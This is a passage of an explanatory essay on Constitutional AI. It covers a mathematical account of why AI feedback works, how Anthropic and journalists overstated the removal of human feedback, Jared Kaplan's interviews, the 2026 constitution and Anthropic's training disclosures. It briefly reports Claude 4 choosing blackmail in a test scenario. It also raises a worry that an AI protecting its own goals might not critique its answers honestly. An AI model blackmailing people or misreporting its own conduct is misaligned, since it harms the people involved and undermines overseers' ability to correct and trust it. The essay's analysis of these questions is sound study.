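Alexander, a psychiatrist, argues that a model can write a good essay against racism and still give racist answers, because what it can say about ethics has little effect on how it normally behaves. He says training connects the two, and likens this to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients use their reasoning to correct automatic thoughts. The wifi example from the supervised stage fits this account, since the model that recommended the hacking app could also explain what was wrong with using it.

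Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, models this idea mathematically. Young starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. In Young's account, a language model already has information about human values from pretraining on human text, but makes little use of it when generating answers. A principle in the prompt brings that information into the model's judgements, and training on those judgements then changes its answers.

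Young represents each answer as a list of numbers, h, and describes three directions in the same space. Answers further along w are more likely to come from the model, answers further along v* are safer, and answers further along v_c do better when the model judges them by the constitution. Training on the judgements changes the first direction:

new w = w + λ × v_c

Here λ sets how far training can move the model. If the answers vary equally in all directions, a small step improves safety whenever v_c and v* have a positive inner product.

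In Young's two-dimensional example, v* is (1, 0), w is (0.1, 0.995) and v_c is (0.95, 0.31). The original model barely favours safe answers, since the inner product of w and v* is 0.1. With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305), or about (0.63, 0.78) when rescaled to length one, so its inner product with v* is 0.63. A bad constitution pointing along (−0.8, 0.6) would lower the inner product to −0.40, and the model would then favour unsafe answers.

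The numbers are invented and Young reports no new experiments, so this shows that such improvement is possible but doesn't prove that it happens this way. Lee and colleagues' same-checkpoint experiment on helpfulness provides some support, since people preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. A stronger judge is therefore not essential, though this experiment did not test harm.

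People supplied the principles and much else, so Young overstates the puzzle by writing that no external information enters the system. But their contributions are far too small to specify what counts as harm in every case, so most of the detail has to come from the pretraining text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the preferences therefore trace back to whatever does the labelling rather than to a sample of people.

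This explanation also implies that a model cannot draw on norms that its pretraining text barely covers. Young expects human feedback to remain necessary for new dilemmas and for the norms of particular cultures. Young also warns that a well-meant principle against being preachy could push a model towards less safe answers. Anthropic used such principles to correct its overreactive assistants, so the effect would be worth measuring. Alexander worries that a future AI with goals of its own to protect might refuse to criticise its answers honestly, even if it understood ethics well.

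## How the company and the press described it

The 2022 paper's claim covers one kind of training data in one experiment. Some accounts that Anthropic and journalists wrote for a wider public broadened the claim, often by changing a single word. Some replaced "labels" with "data", and others presented a result about harm as a result about human feedback in general. Readers could also easily mistake a finding about a research model for a fact about Claude, the product. Other accounts kept the claim's limits, sometimes by including a single word.

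### From "labels" to "data"

Anthropic published Claude's principles on 9 May 2023, in the post that included the sentence about "no human data on harmlessness". The Decoder's article *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* repeated this claim as fact and made it stronger, writing that the model gets no "human-generated data on safety or harmlessness". Anthropic's "human data" can generously be read as shorthand for human labels. "Human-generated data" can't be read that way, because it also covers the prompts that crowdworkers typed to provoke the model.

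The same article contains evidence against the claim. Just before the claim, The Decoder explained that the model critiques its answers using the principles "and some examples", which Anthropic's researchers wrote and which deal partly with harm. It also reported that Anthropic added a rule against passing judgement after the AI became too judgemental, so somebody at the company must have read the answers and disliked their tone.

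### From harm to all human feedback

Engadget ran its story under the line "Who needs a human in the training loop?" and concluded that, essentially, "the human in the loop has been replaced by an AI". By the loop it meant people providing "quality control and feedback on the outputs". Engadget also quotes Anthropic's explanation that contractors used to choose the answer that was "more helpful, or more harmless". The researchers gave only the harmlessness judgments to a model, and people still judged helpfulness.

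The Decoder used the heading "AI feedback replaces human feedback" and counted "independence from human contractors" among the advantages. The heading is accurate for harm labels, but even the experiment was not independent of contractors, since it relied on crowdworkers for both training and testing.

*Constitutional AI*, an explainer published in May 2026 by TDWI, a training organisation for data professionals, draws a similar contrast. TDWI says the method uses written principles "rather than inferring values from human preference ratings". It compares this with training in which a model's values are hard to state because they emerge from "a statistical process". But Constitutional AI ends in the same statistical process, which adjusts the assistant according to a preference model's scores. The principles guide the AI judge, but someone still has to test the assistant to find out what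 values it learned.

TDWI also describes the model as trained to critique its own outputs, although in 2022 the researchers left the critiques out of the training data.

### Accounts that kept the limits

Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, wrote that the AI uses the principles to critique and revise its responses "rather than relying solely on human feedback". The word "solely" makes the sentence accurate, because the 2022 model was still trained partly on human feedback, but the sentence leaves out what that feedback was for. People judged helpfulness and the model judged harm, but a reader could suppose that they shared the work of judging harm.

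The Verge was more precise in its May 2023 article *AI startup Anthropic wants to write a new constitution for safe AI*. It first described people rating a chatbot's output for "things like hate speech and toxicity". It then wrote that in Constitutional AI "this work is primarily managed by the chatbot itself", and added in brackets that humans are still needed for later evaluation. "This work" refers only to rating for harm, not helpfulness, and the bracketed note covers the crowdworkers who tested the finished assistants. The phrase "the chatbot itself" is less accurate, since the judge was a separate model.

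Mezha (2023), a Ukrainian technology site, retold The Verge's story and kept both the word "mainly" and the caveat about further evaluation. The Decoder could therefore have summarised without strengthening the wording.

### Jared Kaplan's interview with Parmy Olson

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, was one of the paper's two corresponding authors. In 2023, shortly before the company published Claude's principles, he explained the method to Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist. Olson published an edited version of the conversation, and the editing may explain some of the loose wording.

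Kaplan first describes people doing the training. "We" ask the AI whether its response followed a principle, and then "we train it to imitate its improved revisions". Kaplan compares the reinforcement stage to a fork in the road, where the AI answers a question in two ways and "we" ask which answer is better under the principles. The subject then changes from "we" to the AI, which "automatically evaluates" its responses and "slowly trains itself to be better and better".

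That last phrase is the least precise in the interview. Researchers chose the prompts, ran the training and picked the settings. "Itself" also implies a single model, when there were several. Kaplan was more exact with The Verge, describing the judge as "a version of the large language model". Later in the conversation with Olson, Kaplan also made clear that Anthropic is in charge, saying that if the company wants different behaviour, "we can alter the principles".

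In the Verge interview, Kaplan says the language model's opinion guides the system to be "more helpful, honest, and harmless", but in the paper, training for helpfulness relied mostly on human labels. Kaplan may have been speaking loosely, or Anthropic may by then have been using AI labels for helpfulness in Claude, as anticipated in the paper.

When Olson asks why Anthropic trains its AI this way, Kaplan first answers that the method spares people from red-teaming the model and dealing with harmful material. This is wrong as an account of the experiment, because crowdworkers had written many of the red-team prompts, and the people who tested the assistants for harmlessness also had to deal with harmful material.

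The statement is more reasonable as a description of what the method makes possible. People who label harm must read two answers to an unpleasant request for each comparison, and Constitutional AI removes that job from training. Models can also write new prompts, although in the experiment they probably started from crowdworkers' examples, so the method still relied on unpleasant work that people had already done.

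Olson objects that an AI supervising its own morals doesn't sound right. Kaplan concedes that the AI's judgement of its own performance may be flawed, and says the test is "ultimately to ask humans to interact with different versions of the AI". Kaplan adds that people are involved, "but not at a large scale". When Olson raises OpenAI's overseas contractors, Kaplan replies that Anthropic has "a smaller set of crowd workers evaluating the models".

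These answers are accurate but incomplete. Both mention people only as judges of the result after training, a role that Engadget and The Decoder left out. In the experiment, crowdworkers also made the helpfulness labels used in training, which outnumbered the test comparisons by more than seven to one. "Not at a large scale" is therefore fair for the testing but not for the training. Kaplan may have been referring to Claude, for which Anthropic has not published such counts.

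Olson goes further in the introduction than Kaplan does in the answers, claiming that self-evaluation gives Claude "much less human oversight than ChatGPT". That is defensible if oversight means human labels on harm, but oversight also includes choosing the principles, reading the answers and deciding what to release, none of which Constitutional AI reduces.

Olson also writes that an AI model "continuously" critiques the chatbot's answers. VentureBeat gave a similar impression in May 2023 when it described the constitution as principles that Claude "must follow when interacting with users". In the 2022 method, the critiques happen only during training, and the finished assistant's training data did not include the principles. A reader who thinks Claude consults the principles in every chat has little reason to ask who prepared that data.

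### From the research model to Claude

Most of these accounts are about Claude, but their evidence comes from the research models of 2022. Anthropic's May 2023 post made the two easy to confuse. In the passage that Engadget quotes, the company reports how "our CAI-model" did in tests and then says that "the model" received no human data on harmlessness. That statement is about the experiment, although the post is about Claude's constitution. The Decoder doesn't mention a research model, so its readers would naturally apply the statement to Claude.

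A month earlier, Anthropic (2023) had described the method more carefully in a policy memo. Anthropic said the method needed less human supervision, and it distinguished the principles used in the research from Claude's.

The claim also may not apply to models trained as products. Bai and colleagues left out human harm labels as a demonstration. A company training a product has no such reason to leave them out, and Anthropic already had tens of thousands of them.

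Anthropic's later account of Claude 4, a generation of models from 2025, adds to the doubt. *Teaching Claude why* examines why Claude 4 chose blackmail in a test scenario. Anthropic writes that at the time "the vast majority of our alignment training was standard chat-based" RLHF data, without examples of the model using tools as an agent. The longer version of the study lists several possible causes, including behavioural training that accidentally rewarded such conduct and gaps in the safety training. The researchers came to believe that the behaviour was largely left over from pretraining and that later training had failed to discourage it.

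People in the field use "RLHF" loosely, and Anthropic may apply it to training in which models made some of the labels, as in 2022. The sentence therefore doesn't prove that people made most of Claude 4's preference labels, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude learned its behaviour from written principles instead of human feedback.

### The constitution of January 2026

In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long explanatory document, replaced the 2023 list of 58 short principles. Nolan describes the change as a move from instructions like choosing the least racist or sexist response towards teaching the AI why it should act in certain ways. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the document's length at over 35,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

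The document had already surfaced late in 2025, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its own values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the text in training. The 2022 assistant could not have recited its principles, because its training data contained only answers shaped by them.

In its post announcing the constitution, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to make many kinds of training data. Claude writes material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might matter, and responses in line with its values. It also ranks possible responses. The last three tasks have counterparts in the 2022 experiment, where models wrote red-team prompts, revised answers and compared pairs of answers, but teaching the model the text of the constitution is new.

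Models have also done some of the drafting, which people did alone in 2022. The constitution lists "several Claude models" as authors alongside five named people, and Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for comments and consulted outside experts.

None of this means that people have stopped comparing answers. Anthropic writes that the model-made data "can be used" to train future versions of Claude, but does not say how much is used. It also calls the constitution the "final authority" with which any other training must be consistent, so it evidently expects other training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, summarised the position accurately for Bloomberg: "Used directly in training, including synthetic data and response ranking". Azar does not suggest that this replaced human feedback.

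The 2026 constitution also treats human oversight differently from the 2022 abstract, where a list of rules or principles was the only human oversight. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude, as its first priority, not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, because current models can behave harmfully as a result of mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Under this view, a written document cannot be the only oversight, because people must be able to step in when training on it goes wrong.

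### What Anthropic discloses about human feedback

Several documents describe the data behind recent Claude models in general terms. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the company's data sources as of December 2025. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5 for the European market. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its Transparency Hub (2026) summarises models released up to October 2026.

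| Document | Contributions from people | Contributions from models |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Human annotation | Synthetic data |
| Anthropic, summary for Opus 5, July 2026 | Chats that users rated or agreed to share; staff use of internal models | Synthetic data, some from unreleased Anthropic models |
| Anthropic, card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Crowd workers' preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing | Synthetic data |
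| Anthropic, Transparency Hub, October 2026 | User data, including feedback and bug reports | Synthetic data |

The September 2026 card has the clearest statement about human feedback. Anthropic writes that crowd workers "help improve our models" through "preference selection", which almost certainly means choosing the better of several answers to produce preference labels. It lists preference selection separately from safety evaluation, which suggests that some of the choices go into training. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 also suggests this, since the table of contents places crowd workers under "Model training and characteristics". Neither card shows whether the workers compare answers for harm.

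Kaplan's remark that people don't have to do red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, may describe what the training method allows, but Anthropic was still paying people to do it more than three years later.

The Opus 5 summary includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without identifying who or what made it. The form has separate entries for public datasets, licensed datasets, other private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data. Under the final entry, for other sources, Anthropic mentions only physical texts it acquired. If crowd workers' comparisons are in the training data, they must fall under one of the earlier entries. They may count as private datasets from third parties, since Anthropic finds its workers through outside platforms.

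Anthropic has also become less specific about its method. It said it used Constitutional AI during reinforcement learning for the Claude 3 models of 2024, and it added a principle on disability rights from its public-input experiment. The Transparency Hub's 2026 entries describe post-training by its goal, which is an assistant whose behaviour "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution". Training towards that goal could use human labels, AI labels or both.

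Models now do part of the testing that Kaplan had assigned to people. To check whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political views even-handedly, Anthropic gives it 1,350 pairs of requests and has another Claude model grade the answers. An AI model also reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. People are still involved. Policy experts, for instance, write instructions for simulated users or read transcripts of safety tests. But a Claude model that grades another Claude model may share its blind spots, so the human tests matter more when models also make the training labels.

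In these documents, Anthropic does not state how many comparisons people make for Claude, whether any of them concern harm, or how it weights them against comparisons made by models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the narrow claim of 2022 has ever been true of a publicly released Claude model.
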